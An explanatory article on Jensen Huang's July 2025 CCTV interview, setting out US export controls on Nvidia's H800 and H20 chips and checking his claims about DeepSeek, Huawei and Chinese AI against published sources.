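# Jensen Huang's July 2025 interview with China Central Television

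## Nvidia, the H20 chip and the export rules up to July 2025

On 20 July 2025 China Central Television (CCTV), the Chinese state broadcaster, aired a long interview with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia. Dong Qian interviewed him for the programme *Face to Face* (*Mianduimian*). Huang had come to Beijing for the China International Supply Chain Expo in the same week that the US government said it would again allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In the interview he praised Chinese AI companies and said that China's AI would advance with or without Nvidia. Following much of the conversation requires some knowledge of nearly three years of American export rules and of the H20, which exists only because of those rules.

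Nvidia designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at the same time. AI developers need them for both training and inference. Training is adjusting a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to fit a body of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is what GPUs do best. In the quarter to 27 April 2025, $39.1 billion of Nvidia's $44.1 billion revenue came from data centres (Nvidia, 2025).

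### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The first broad controls on AI chips came in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began to require a licence for shipping Nvidia's leading chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. An export licence is permission to send a controlled product to a given destination or buyer, and BIS can refuse it. CSIS, in *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023), gave the aim as restraining China's military modernisation. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

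Under that first rule, a chip's need for a licence depended partly on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia therefore brought out two chips with slower links for Chinese customers, the A800 and the H800. Their links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The H100's links run at 900 gigabytes a second. Nvidia changed little else about the H800, and had about seven months to sell it before the U.S. government stopped the sales.

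BIS rewrote the rule in October 2023. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, BIS explained that the original controls had left China with chips that could train models almost as well as the best ones. The new version replaced the link-speed test with limits on total processing performance and on performance density, which is roughly processing power per unit of chip area. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *All In*, read this as a message to chip designers not to bother making a high-performance chip for China, because the rules would eventually restrict it too.

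On 23 October 2023, the US government ordered Nvidia to stop exporting the H800. Seventeen days later, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), of the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China, and that one of them, the H20, ran language models over 20% faster than the banned H100.

### What the H20 can and cannot do

The H20 is an H100 with much of its processor switched off. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists 78 working processor blocks, compared with 132 in the fastest H100. The H20's performance density is 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). But the 2023 limits no longer covered links between chips, and they did not cover memory bandwidth, which is how much data a chip can read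 from its memory each second. Nvidia could therefore give the H20 more memory than the H100, faster memory, and the H100's full link speed. The H100 figures below come from Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications* and the H20 figures from Wccftech.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 terabytes/s | 4.0 terabytes/s |
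| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes |
| Link speed | 900 gigabytes/s | 900 gigabytes/s |

An idealised example shows why this combination matters. If a model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and stores each parameter in one byte, the chip must read 37 billion bytes from memory to write the next token for a single user. This takes about 9 milliseconds on the H20, which reads 4.0 terabytes a second, and about 11 on the H100. At roughly two operations per parameter, the calculation takes the H20 only half a millisecond, and it spends the rest of the time waiting for memory. The H20 therefore writes text about a fifth faster than the H100 in this example, despite having less than a sixth of its processing power.

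In training, the result is reversed, and the H100 is between six and seven times as fast as the H20. The chip works on thousands of tokens together and reads the parameters once for all of them, so its speed depends on how fast it does arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to run the model forward and four to work out how each parameter should change. For this model that is 6 × 37 billion, or 222 billion operations per token, which take the H20 about 1.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 0.22.

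The example is simplified. Large models often hold far more parameters than they use for any one token, so an operator has to spread them over several chips, which then lose time exchanging data. Long conversations also take up memory, and no chip reaches its rated speed in practice. The example favors the H20 mainly because it ignores that operators usually serve many users at once. If every request used the same 37 billion parameters, the chip could read them once for all requests. Beyond about 22 simultaneous requests, the H20's arithmetic would then take longer than the H100's reading, making the H100 faster. *Ban the H20*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, accordingly limits its claim that the H20 has 25% less delay between tokens to "low batch sizes", meaning few requests at a time.

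The H20 is generally weak for training and strong for inference, so supporters of exporting it can cite its limited processor, while those who want a ban can cite its memory.

By 2025, the distinction between training and inference had also begun to blur. *The H20 Problem*, published that April by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued that developers now use inference to build models as well as to run them. For instance, they have existing models write training data, and they use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Also, although a single H20 is weak for training, a buyer with enough money can partly make up for this by using more chips. IFP suspected that the Chinese company Tencent had done so for its model Hunyuan-Large, but the evidence is weaker than IFP's confidence suggests.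 Tencent's published code mentions H20s, but in instructions that cover only fine-tuning, the lighter training that comes after the main run.

### The licence requirement of April 2025

By early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. IFP calculated that this came to some 1.3 million chips, at about $12,000 each, and urged BIS to stop the shipments. It based its legal argument on an existing ban on supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200 million billion single-precision operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. By IFP's count, about 2,700 H20s would reach that speed, so the buyers would need nearly 500 separate clusters to stay under it. IFP used the H20's speed in a reduced-precision format, however, and the chip's full 32-bit speed would put the threshold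 nearer 4,500 chips. Even then, the buyers would have to split their chips into almost 300 clusters, when data centre operators have every reason to group them into larger ones.

The government had already told Nvidia on 9 April that the H20 now needed a licence for export to China, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 15 April, gives the official reason as the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Also on 9 April, NPR reported, in a story that IFP cites, that the administration was backing off a crackdown on the H20 after a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. On 14 April officials told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*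 that the restriction also covered the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

In its April notice, Nvidia warned of charges of "up to approximately $5.5 billion" for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The charge it reported in its 28 May results was $4.5 billion. People often confuse these figures, neither of which includes lost sales. In the quarter those results covered, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the rule took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion more in sales the following quarter.

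### Huang's case against the controls

Huang made his fullest argument in May, in *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), published in the business newsletter Stratechery. Its writer, Ben Thompson, spoke to him in Taiwan after Huang's keynote at the Computex trade show. Huang said Nvidia was writing off $5.5 billion (the company had not yet released the lower figure), had walked away from $15 billion of sales, and was giving up a market worth about $50 billion a year. He also said there was not much left to cut from the H20, so Nvidia could not simply design a weaker chip.

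The larger part concerned what he calls the technology stack, the layers on which AI runs, from chips through systems and software to models and applications. A computing platform with many users attracts developers, whose programs attract more users and then more developers. Huang argued that if American companies were shut out of China, Chinese developers would build up a Chinese platform that could later spread to the rest of the world. He thought the AI diffusion rule was the same mistake. The Biden administration had issued that rule in January 2025 to extend chip licensing to most of the world and cap computing power for many countries. The Trump administration had just withdrawn it. Huang said that anyone who believed banning the H20 would end China's ability to do AI was "deeply uninformed".

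Nvidia's own history is good evidence that the feedback loop is real, but its implications for export policy are less clear. The argument depends on Chinese companies staying on American chips if Washington lets them, and CSIS pointed out in 2023 that Beijing's drive to make its own chips began long before the Biden-era controls. If Beijing wants a domestic platform regardless, H20 sales may delay it, or they may just supply Chinese developers until it is ready.

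IFP argued instead that making H20s would leave fewer chips for American buyers, because Nvidia could sell every chip it was able to make. That seems right over a year or two, but it cannot fully hold in the short run. Nvidia would hardly have booked a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20 stock and purchase commitments if it could have switched all of them to other customers.

Huang often cites a statistic about Chinese AI researchers, but he gave Thompson two different versions of it. At one point he said that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and at another that half of the developers are in the Chinese market. Huang himself remarked that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ many researchers from China, who count towards the first claim but not the second. Only the second supports his argument, because the export rules don't stop a researcher in San Francisco from using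 Nvidia's chips.

### The days before the trip

Huang and other technology executives spent these months lobbying Donald Trump to reverse the April decision, as Kurtenbach (2025) recounts in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*. By July, Nvidia was the most valuable company in the world. On 9 July it became the first company to reach a market value of $4 trillion. Huang met Trump at the White House the next day. Neither side would say what was on the agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Meets With Trump Ahead of CEO’s China Trip* (2025).

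On 11 July, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Huang about his trip to China. Both sit on the Senate Banking Committee. They asked him to stay away from companies suspected of undermining the chip controls, companies that work with China's military or intelligence services, and anyone on the US restricted export list. Business Day's *Nvidia CEO urged to avoid China firms undermining US chip controls* (2025) quotes their worry that the visit "could legitimise companies that co-operate closely with the Chinese military". It was their second letter to him in under two months. The first, which the Office of Senator Jim Banks published as *Banks, Warren Press NVIDIA on National Security Risks of Shanghai R&D Facility* (2025), concerned Nvidia's reported plan for a research site in Shanghai.

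Two days after the second letter, Zakaria asked Huang on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2025) whether selling to China would put the best American chips into Chinese weapons programmes. Huang said there was no need to worry. He said the Chinese military would not build on American technology because "they simply can't rely on it" when Washington could cut off the supply at any time. He added that China already had plenty of supercomputers of its own.

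The first of these reasons conflicts with Huang's case for selling to China. If the threat of a cut-off is enough to keep the army away from Nvidia, it should also deter Chinese companies, and his whole case depends on those companies building on American chips. CSIS's note on the 2023 rules also cited contrary evidence from another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which had found that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory had been getting restricted American chips through smugglers.

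## What Huang told China Central Television

People use "Huang's CCTV interview" to refer to two things. On 15 July 2025, the day before the expo opened, Huang spoke briefly to a CCTV reporter about the return of the H20. His long conversation with Dong Qian aired on *Face to Face* on 20 July. The two are easy to confuse because the programme replays part of the H20 announcement.

### The announcement of 15 July

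Huang's English was ambiguous. Kurtenbach quotes him as saying that the US government "has approved for us filing licenses to start shipping H20s", which could mean that Washington had granted the licences, or only that it had told Nvidia to go ahead and apply. Chinese state media took it the first way. Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the state-run newspaper Global Times, carried CCTV's Chinese version in *黄仁勋:将开始向中国市场销售H20芯片* ("Jensen Huang: sales of H20 chips to the Chinese market will begin", 2025). In that version, Huang says that the government has approved Nvidia's export licence and that the company can start shipping. The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade (CCPIT), the state-backed body that runs the expo, republished an English story from the same newspaper, *H20 chips cleared for sales to Chinese market* (2025), which first reports that the US has granted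 export permits and then quotes Huang's ambiguous sentence.

Nvidia's written statement supports the second reading. Nvidia said that it was filing applications, that the government had assured it "that licenses will be granted", and that it hoped to start deliveries soon. *Jensen Huang*, a South Korean report in Asia Business Daily, included both the approval reported by CCTV and the assurance reported by Nvidia without remarking on the difference. They differ because an assurance left Washington free to delay the licences, attach conditions to them or change its mind.

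Huang clarified this the next day. "The U.S. government is processing the licenses", he told reporters in Beijing, according to Caixin Global's *Nvidia Will Soon Be Allowed to Resume Sales of AI Chips* (2025), and he expected them very shortly. He also said that Nvidia had received no new orders. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Boss Expects US to Move Fast on First H20 China Licenses* (2025) gives the same account of the licences but reports that the company had plenty of orders to fill. Both accounts can be right if Bloomberg was counting orders from before the April restriction. That would fit Huang's remark, quoted in Liu and Zheng's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Hails China's AI Innovation, Seeks Win-Win Path* (2025), that the "first unknown" was when customers would place new ones. Nvidia would then have to restart production. Huang estimated that going from an order to a finished AI supercomputer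 can take up to nine months, according to an English text of the same press conference in Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*.

Newsday (2025) quotes Huang as saying of his part in the decision, "I don't think I changed [Trump's] mind", and reports his view that the matter depended on the two governments and their trade talks.

When *Face to Face* aired on 20 July, its narrator still said that US regulators had approved the licences, four days after Huang had described them as pending. An American official confirmed the first ones only in August, as RTHK's *Nvidia 'starting to get chip export licences to China'* (2025) reported on 9 August.

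### The making of *Face to Face*

The programme is as much a profile as an interview. Dong asks about fifteen questions, most a single line long. Between questions, a narrator tells the story of Nvidia and the expo over footage of Huang in a Tang suit instead of his usual leather jacket. Huang began his opening speech in Chinese and switched to English partway through. He told Dong that giving it all in Chinese would have taken half an hour.

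CCTV also published a written digest in Chinese, which Huanqiu's *黄仁勋谈中国AI市场* ("Jensen Huang on China's AI market") reproduces. Its credits name Dong as the reporter and acknowledge CCPIT's help with filming. CCPIT had invited Huang to Beijing and was running the event the programme celebrates, so the interview was unlikely to be hostile.

The fullest English version is a transcript from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on China and technology. It labels all of Huang's remarks the same way, although some come from other occasions and were not answers to Dong. His praise of Chinese electric cars, for example, comes from the 16 July press conference, and a passage on AI that can reason comes from his talk the next day with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud.

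The transcript also reads like uncorrected speech-recognition output. Nvidia appears as "video" and "Invidia", and Moore's law as "Morse lock". The talk with Wang Jian is dated 17 January, while Geopolitechs' *Jensen Huang’s Fireside Chat with Wang Jian at the Chain Expo* gives the correct date of 17 July. One question is also wrong. Dong appears to ask why Huang wakes up anxious, but Huang answers that there are self-driving cars all over China.

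Cleaned-up English excerpts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says China Is Unique, Singular Market* (Zhang, 2025), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, solve that puzzle. In them, Dong asks how soon everything that moves will be robotic, and Huang answers, "It's now." But the excerpts also contain errors. In the transcript, Huang describes AI's technology stack with the words "Underneath are chips", while Zhang has "Underneath our chips, there are systems", which reverses the order of the stack.

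### Supply chains and the H20

Dong's first substantial question was how the expo could help companies facing global uncertainty. Huang called China's supply chain one of the world's great miracles. He said companies were spreading production across more countries, which gave China an opportunity to sell its manufacturing technology to the new factories. He thought the world's supply chains were too complex to realistically separate completely, and that their interdependence made them more resilient.

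The export rules are far less extreme than complete separation. They can stop one kind of chip from reaching one country while nearly all other trade continues. Huang's own example also shows the risk of interdependence. He said an Nvidia supercomputer has about one and a half million components and nobody can build it if one is missing. His answer to that risk was agility and spare capacity, which a company has to pay for and doesn't get from interdependence alone.

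The conversation then turned to the H20. Some people said the chip fell short of what the Chinese market needed, Dong put to him, and others worried that it would put pressure on domestic innovation. Huang replied that there was "no way to stop the pace of domestic innovation" and that Nvidia could contribute to it. (The transcript has "no way to stop the mess" here, and Zhang's version is clearly the right one.)

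He explained this with the technology stack. If one layer is not advancing quickly, engineers can innovate in the layer above or below to keep the whole stack moving forward. His example was the Chinese company DeepSeek, which he said had redesigned its R1 model to take advantage of the H20 and achieved world-class results. He was confident that China could adapt to whatever resources it had.

One layer can compensate for another, since a more efficient model needs less computing for the same result. But Dong had asked about pressure on domestic innovation, and the companies with the most to fear from the H20 were Chinese chipmakers. A good foreign chip helps DeepSeek, which develops models, but takes sales from Chinese companies trying to replace Nvidia. Huang's answer addressed Nvidia's customers but not its competitors. Discussing Huawei later in the programme, he said that Chinese chip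 companies would serve the market if Nvidia were absent, which implies that Nvidia's presence takes business from them.

### Export controls and a "singular" market

Dong next asked Huang whether Nvidia could supply China with its newest and best chips if there were no American export controls, and who would then suffer or benefit. Huang replied that "those things are hard to say". He added that innovation usually needs constraints, and that DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi were the kind of innovative designs that often come from working under pressure.

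Huang never said who would gain or lose. Taken literally, his reply suggests that the controls helped Chinese developers somewhat and that lifting them would remove an incentive to invent, which is odd because he was lobbying to have them relaxed. The evidence is thin, because three successful models from companies short of chips don't show that those companies would have done worse with more. He had been much more direct at the press conference about supplying better chips. Liu and Zheng report that he said he hoped to get more advanced chips than the H20 into China.

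When Dong asked how important China was to him, Huang said it was "not one of many markets" but "a singular unique market". Nvidia had been there for 30 years, he said. He listed friends from that time, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi, and said he had worked with Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, since the company began. He said China had one of the world's two largest populations of computer scientists and a huge number of consumers. The long-term consequences of staying out of China were unknown, he said, "but I doubt that it's positive".

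Huang did not say who would be worse off without the Chinese market. Nvidia would lose revenue, as its spring results had already shown. The disputed question in export policy is whether the United States would also be worse off, and Huang's comments to Dong about the market's size and energy do not settle it. A large and inventive market gives Nvidia good reason to want to sell there, but American officials who worry about China's capabilities could cite the same qualities as a reason for caution.

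### Huawei and competition

Huang's best-known remarks in the programme were about Huawei, which makes phones, telecoms equipment and AI chips. He said, "If we're not here, Huawei will find a way", and that China's AI market would advance "with or without" Nvidia. He described Huawei as much bigger than Nvidia in scale. He seems to have meant its workforce and range of products, since Nvidia had just become the world's most valuable company. He praised Huawei's chip design, systems, software and phones, and said it would do well at whatever it tried.

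The narrator cited figures from the market research firm IDC that appear to support Huang. Domestic chips rose from 14% of China's market for data centre accelerators in 2023 to 34.6% in 2024. The programme attributed this rise to the restrictions on imported chips, but Nvidia was allowed to sell the H20 in China throughout 2024. Market share is also weak evidence of quality or of whether customers could get enough chips. Huang's prediction that somebody would serve the market is easy to believe, but it doesn't specify how well.

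Huang had been asked about Huawei at the press conference, and accounts of his answer differ. In Liu and Zheng's version, he said it was "just a matter of time" before Huawei's chips could replace Nvidia's for training large language models. He added that he had been in the business for 30 years and Huawei for only a few, and that its being "already on the dance floor" showed how formidable it was. In Geopolitechs' version, he made the much stronger claim that Huawei had already reached comparable levels in a short time. Liu and Zheng's wording sounds more like him and is probably safer to rely on.

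Dong asked whether Huawei was a competitor or a partner. Huang replied that it was a competitor, but that one could admire competitors and have good relationships with them, and that they were "not enemies". He said he hoped to compete with Huawei for many years. He added that nations compete too and that all of this can coexist.

When Dong asked if he liked competition, Huang said he loved it. He said the previous generation of chief executives had described business as war, but he disagreed because a market needs competitors to grow. Nvidia buys processors from its rival Intel and rents cloud services from companies that design chips to compete with its own. Huang was optimistic that the United States and China would find a way to compete and cooperate that let American companies serve the Chinese market.

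This is a fair description of the chip industry, but it only partly applies to governments. Nvidia and Intel compete for customers, and neither has to worry that the other will use its products in a weapon. An American official worried about Chinese supercomputers could agree with everything Huang said about Intel and still want to keep the licence requirement for the H20.

The last part of the programme was personal. Dong asked Huang about the anxiety he had once said he wakes up with, and Huang answered, "I always feel like we're going out of business." The narrator explained that Nvidia had nearly gone bankrupt twice and that Huang still often opened company meetings by saying it was 30 days from bankruptcy. Huang told Dong that the feeling had never left him and that he hoped it never would. He said that being chief executive was mostly not much fun, though he enjoyed seeing what customers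 built with Nvidia's help. Asked if he really wanted to continue into his 80s, he said he should do the job for as long as he was the best person for it.

### CCTV's Chinese digest

The written digest is shorter than the programme, and its editors made the interview more triumphant. In the full headline, they declare, with an exclamation mark, that the pace of Chinese innovation cannot possibly be blocked. Huang said roughly that, but in reply to a worry that *selling* the H20 would hold China back. Without that context, the headline sounds like a comment on American attempts to hold China back.

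The editors changed the exchange about export controls the most. In the transcript, Dong asks Huang to assume that the controls do not exist. In the digest, she asks what would happen if Nvidia could supply its most advanced chips according to the Chinese market's needs, without mentioning controls. The digest omits Huang's caution that the answer is hard to say, so he appears to go straight to the creative value of constraints. It then adds a sentence in which he says that over the past two or three years Chinese AI researchers have produced breakthroughs unlike anything elsewhere, and that he admires them greatly. That sentence is in neither the transcript nor Zhang's excerpts. It may come from footage that the broadcast left out, or from another conversation that week.

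The editors also moved his praise of DeepSeek. He had cited DeepSeek as an example of one layer of the stack making up for another, but the digest puts the praise after the remarks on constraints, where it looks like further proof that pressure produces good ideas. The editors changed his comment that America "won't" manufacture everything by itself into a statement that it cannot. They left out his hope that the two countries would find a way to cooperate and his remark that competition between nations can coexist with competition between companies.

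Not every change in the digest flattered China. It omits Huang's statement that Huawei is much bigger than Nvidia, which a propagandist would surely have kept, and some of the cuts probably just saved space. The digest is more reliable than the English transcript on names and dates. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, summarised the interview similarly, reporting Huang's points that innovation cannot be stopped, that DeepSeek succeeded on a lesser chip, and that a rival is not an enemy.

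In no version does Dong ask about military use of Nvidia's chips, smuggling or the risks of AI. The first two were public issues. The senators' letter of 11 July had touched on both, and the Global Times story that CCPIT republished on 16 July included Huang's answer to CNN about the Chinese military. In *Face to Face*, he calls AI "the greatest equalizer ever" and predicts that it will be bigger than electricity and the internet, and Dong doesn't ask what could go wrong. The programme is edited, so she may have asked such questions and cut the answers. On CCTV, the closest he came to any of these subjects was to say that many countries have many laws and regulations, and that Nvidia has to comply with them all.

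## His praise of Chinese models and open source, checked against the record

When Huang praised R1's redesign on *Face to Face*, he also said that DeepSeek had built the model on H20s. CCTV's Chinese digest, which Huanqiu carried, includes the same claim, so it isn't an error in the poor English transcript. But according to DeepSeek's own papers, the company used a different chip.

### The chips behind R1

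DeepSeek made R1 by further training an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, mainly through reinforcement learning. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the earlier China chip with slowed links, using 2.788 million chip-hours. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the further training at 147,000 chip-hours, all on H800s. A cluster of 512 ran for about 198 hours to produce a trial version, R1-Zero, and for about 80 more to produce R1. DeepSeek had also used older A100s for preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

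These figures also caused confusion about cost. A Reuters story carried by CTV News reported that R1 had cost $294,000 to train, the price of 147,000 hours at $2 an hour. That excludes V3, which cost $5.6 million at the same rate, not counting earlier research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warned that people often mix up the two stages.

US officials have disputed DeepSeek's account of its hardware, telling Reuters in June 2025 that the company had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither version supports what Huang said on television a month later.

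Some of his critics made much the same mistake. After Washington reversed the H20 ban, the House Select Committee on China repeated its earlier finding that H20s were "instrumental" in enabling R1. The H20 was a convenient example both for Huang, who wanted to show how well Chinese engineers could adapt, and for the committee, which wanted to show that the chip was dangerous.

### What DeepSeek redesigned, and for which chip

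R1 has the same architecture as V3, so the redesign Huang admired happened before R1. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on hardware by DeepSeek's engineers, explains the redesign. Four of the engineers' choices save memory, arithmetic or data traffic.

The first is compressed attention memory. To write each new token, a language model uses all the earlier ones. It stores numbers called keys and values for each earlier token so it doesn't have to recompute them. V3 multiplies a token's internal vector by a learned matrix to get a much shorter vector, stores that with a small addition for the token's position, and derives the keys and values from it when needed. This takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that is about 7 gigabytes instead of 52, which an H20 could read in 1.8 milliseconds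 instead of 13.

That leaves room on an H20 for more conversations at once, but it doesn't help with the chip's main weakness, slow arithmetic, because keys and values have to be calculated. Zhao and colleagues note that attention calculations usually take most of the time in long conversations.

V3 is also a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, while an ordinary "dense" model uses all of them. Most of V3's parameters sit in blocks called experts, 256 to a layer. A small router picks eight of these for each token, and every token also uses one shared expert. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training it takes 250 billion operations per token, about a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B needs.

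The design reduces the arithmetic, but memory still has to hold every expert. This suits the H20 very well. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. A server with eight H20s has 768, while one with eight H800s has only 640. The design also preserves the H20's advantage for longer as the number of users grows, because their requests use different experts and the chip can't serve them all by reading the same 37 billion parameters once.

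The one byte per parameter comes from 8-bit arithmetic. Most developers trained in 16 bits, which takes twice the memory and, in theory, twice the computing time. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so a few unusually large values can ruin the precision of the rest. To preserve precision, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale and regularly moved running totals into a 32-bit format. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. 8-bit arithmetic helps on any chip that supports it, including the H20.

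The traffic limits are the part most clearly made for the H800. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over eight machines with eight chips each. If a token's eight experts were all on different machines, a chip would have to send the token over the network eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines, which at least halves the worst case. The chip sends one copy to each machine, where faster internal links pass it on. DeepSeek also had chips calculate on one batch while another was in transit. Communication would otherwise have taken about as long as calculation, so overlapping them could save nearly half the time.

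Zhao and colleagues say explicitly that these measures compensate for the H800's reduced link bandwidth. The H20 has no such limit. Restricting traffic between machines would still help the H20, because that traffic depends on the network, but an engineer designing for it would have worried much more about arithmetic speed.

Another feature of V3 happens to suit the H20. V3 can predict the token after next and then check that prediction. The predictions are right 80% to 90% of the time, and the technique lets V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast. When an H20 serves few users, it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so it has spare computing capacity for the checks.

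At his press conference on 16 July, Huang had said that the H20's high memory bandwidth made it "a great fit" for models like DeepSeek and Kimi. That is a sound claim about inference, but on CCTV he wrongly extended it to how DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek relied on H800s even to serve its users, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

### Nvidia's help to DeepSeek

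Nvidia may have helped with the redesign. In a letter of 28 January 2026 to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek make large gains in training efficiency (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He based this on Nvidia's own records, in which the company credited an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and boasted that V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours".

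The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which DeepSeek had published 13 months earlier, uses both phrases word for word to describe DeepSeek's own work. Nvidia's staff could have copied them from the report, so the quotations show that Nvidia was proud of the result but not that Nvidia caused it. The committee may well have better evidence in the documents. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), the records also show Nvidia proposing to offer DeepSeek as a product for businesses. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) quotes Nvidia's explanation that it worked with DeepSeek to promote the AI "ecosystem flywheel" and improve its own products.

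If the committee is right about the help, Huang's mistake is harder to understand, because his own engineers would have known which chip they were working with.

### Whether constraint produced the innovation

Huang's second claim on *Face to Face* was that constraint had helped to produce R1, Qwen and Kimi. This is true of V3's traffic limits, as DeepSeek itself says. V3's other features have more ordinary origins. Zhao and colleagues justify compressed attention memory by pointing out that models' demand for memory grows by more than 1,000% a year while the supply of fast memory grows by less than 50%, a problem that every developer has. Google researchers had published large mixture-of-experts models years before V3. Nvidia's own software had supported 8-bit training for some time, although no large open model had used it.

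R1 became famous for its reasoning, which owes even less to a shortage of chips. For each problem, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers, scored them mainly by whether the final result was correct, and adjusted the parameters to make the better-than-average answers more likely. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This method needs a lot of computation. At 512 answers a step for 10,400 steps, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers, some tens of thousands of tokens long. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating such samples a critical bottleneck, so a company with more chips could have run more experiments.

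DeepSeek has also said that the controls held it back. Its engineers designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but they write that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited them to just over 2,000. They also had to set aside up to 20 of each H800 processor's blocks at a time to manage data traffic. Some of their engineering effort went into recovering performance that Nvidia had removed to comply with the controls.

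Qwen is a doubtful example for another reason. Zhao and colleagues list its maker, Alibaba, with Google and Meta among companies that train on clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. Even DeepSeek once had more chips than most of its Chinese rivals, which helped it innovate by helping it recruit. Reuters reported that it attracted some of China's best researchers partly because it was one of the few Chinese companies running a supercomputer built from A100s.

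Huang gave a reason to doubt that scarcity is special to China. He said at the press conference that Nvidia's own engineers, who have AI supercomputers, keep asking for ten times more computing power. If everyone in AI feels short of chips, everyone has a motive to economise. The controls probably changed what Chinese engineers worked on, but there is little sign that they made the engineers more inventive overall.

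### Half of the world's AI researchers

Huang's figure for Chinese AI researchers was already changing before he gave Stratechery two versions of it in May. At a press session during Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2025, he said that 50% of the world's AI researchers *come from* China. He added that every American AI lab has many excellent Chinese researchers, according to the Chinese text in Wenxuecity (2025). In Beijing on 16 July, he said that close to 50% *are based in* China, according to the English text from Geopolitechs.

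The two statements are hard to reconcile. Suppose there are 100 AI researchers and 50 come from China. If 15 of those 50 work abroad, China would need 15 foreign researchers to have 50 working there. Huang's remark about American labs implies that the number abroad is large. Unless a great many foreign researchers have moved to China, the March version can be right only if the July version is too high. A translator may have made the change, since the English text reads like an edited version of the session.

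In his talk with Wang Jian the next day, Huang said that Chinese researchers publish more papers than anyone else on the main open archive for AI research. This measure counts papers instead of people, but it has the same ambiguity, because a Chinese researcher may work in California. On *Face to Face* he was more careful and spoke only of China's large population of computer scientists.

### Open source and the "safest path"

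Huang made his important remarks on open source outside the CCTV interview, though news reports often combine the two. In his speech at the Supply Chain Expo on 16 July, he called China's open-source AI "a catalyst for global progress", as quoted by Catterall (2025) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘doing our best’ to serve China*. He also said that open source was essential for AI safety because it encouraged countries to work together on standards, benchmarks and protective measures. He went further in his talk with Wang Jian on 17 July, calling open source "the safest path" and saying that "transparency invites scrutiny", according to Geopolitechs' transcript.

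Most of the models he meant are, strictly speaking, open-weight. Anyone can download the parameters, but the developers usually don't release the training data.

The claim about global progress holds up well. When DeepSeek released R1, it also released six smaller models trained on 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. It built four of them from Alibaba's Qwen and two from Meta's Llama, so borrowing went both ways between China and the United States. People can also run DeepSeek's models cheaply. According to Zhao and colleagues, a server costing about $10,000 can run all of V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second. But Huang exaggerated in saying R1 came first. In the press conference text, he calls it the world's first open-source "inference" model, presumably meaning reasoning, since Chinese uses the same word for both. The R1 paper itself compares the six smaller models with an earlier open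 reasoning model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview.

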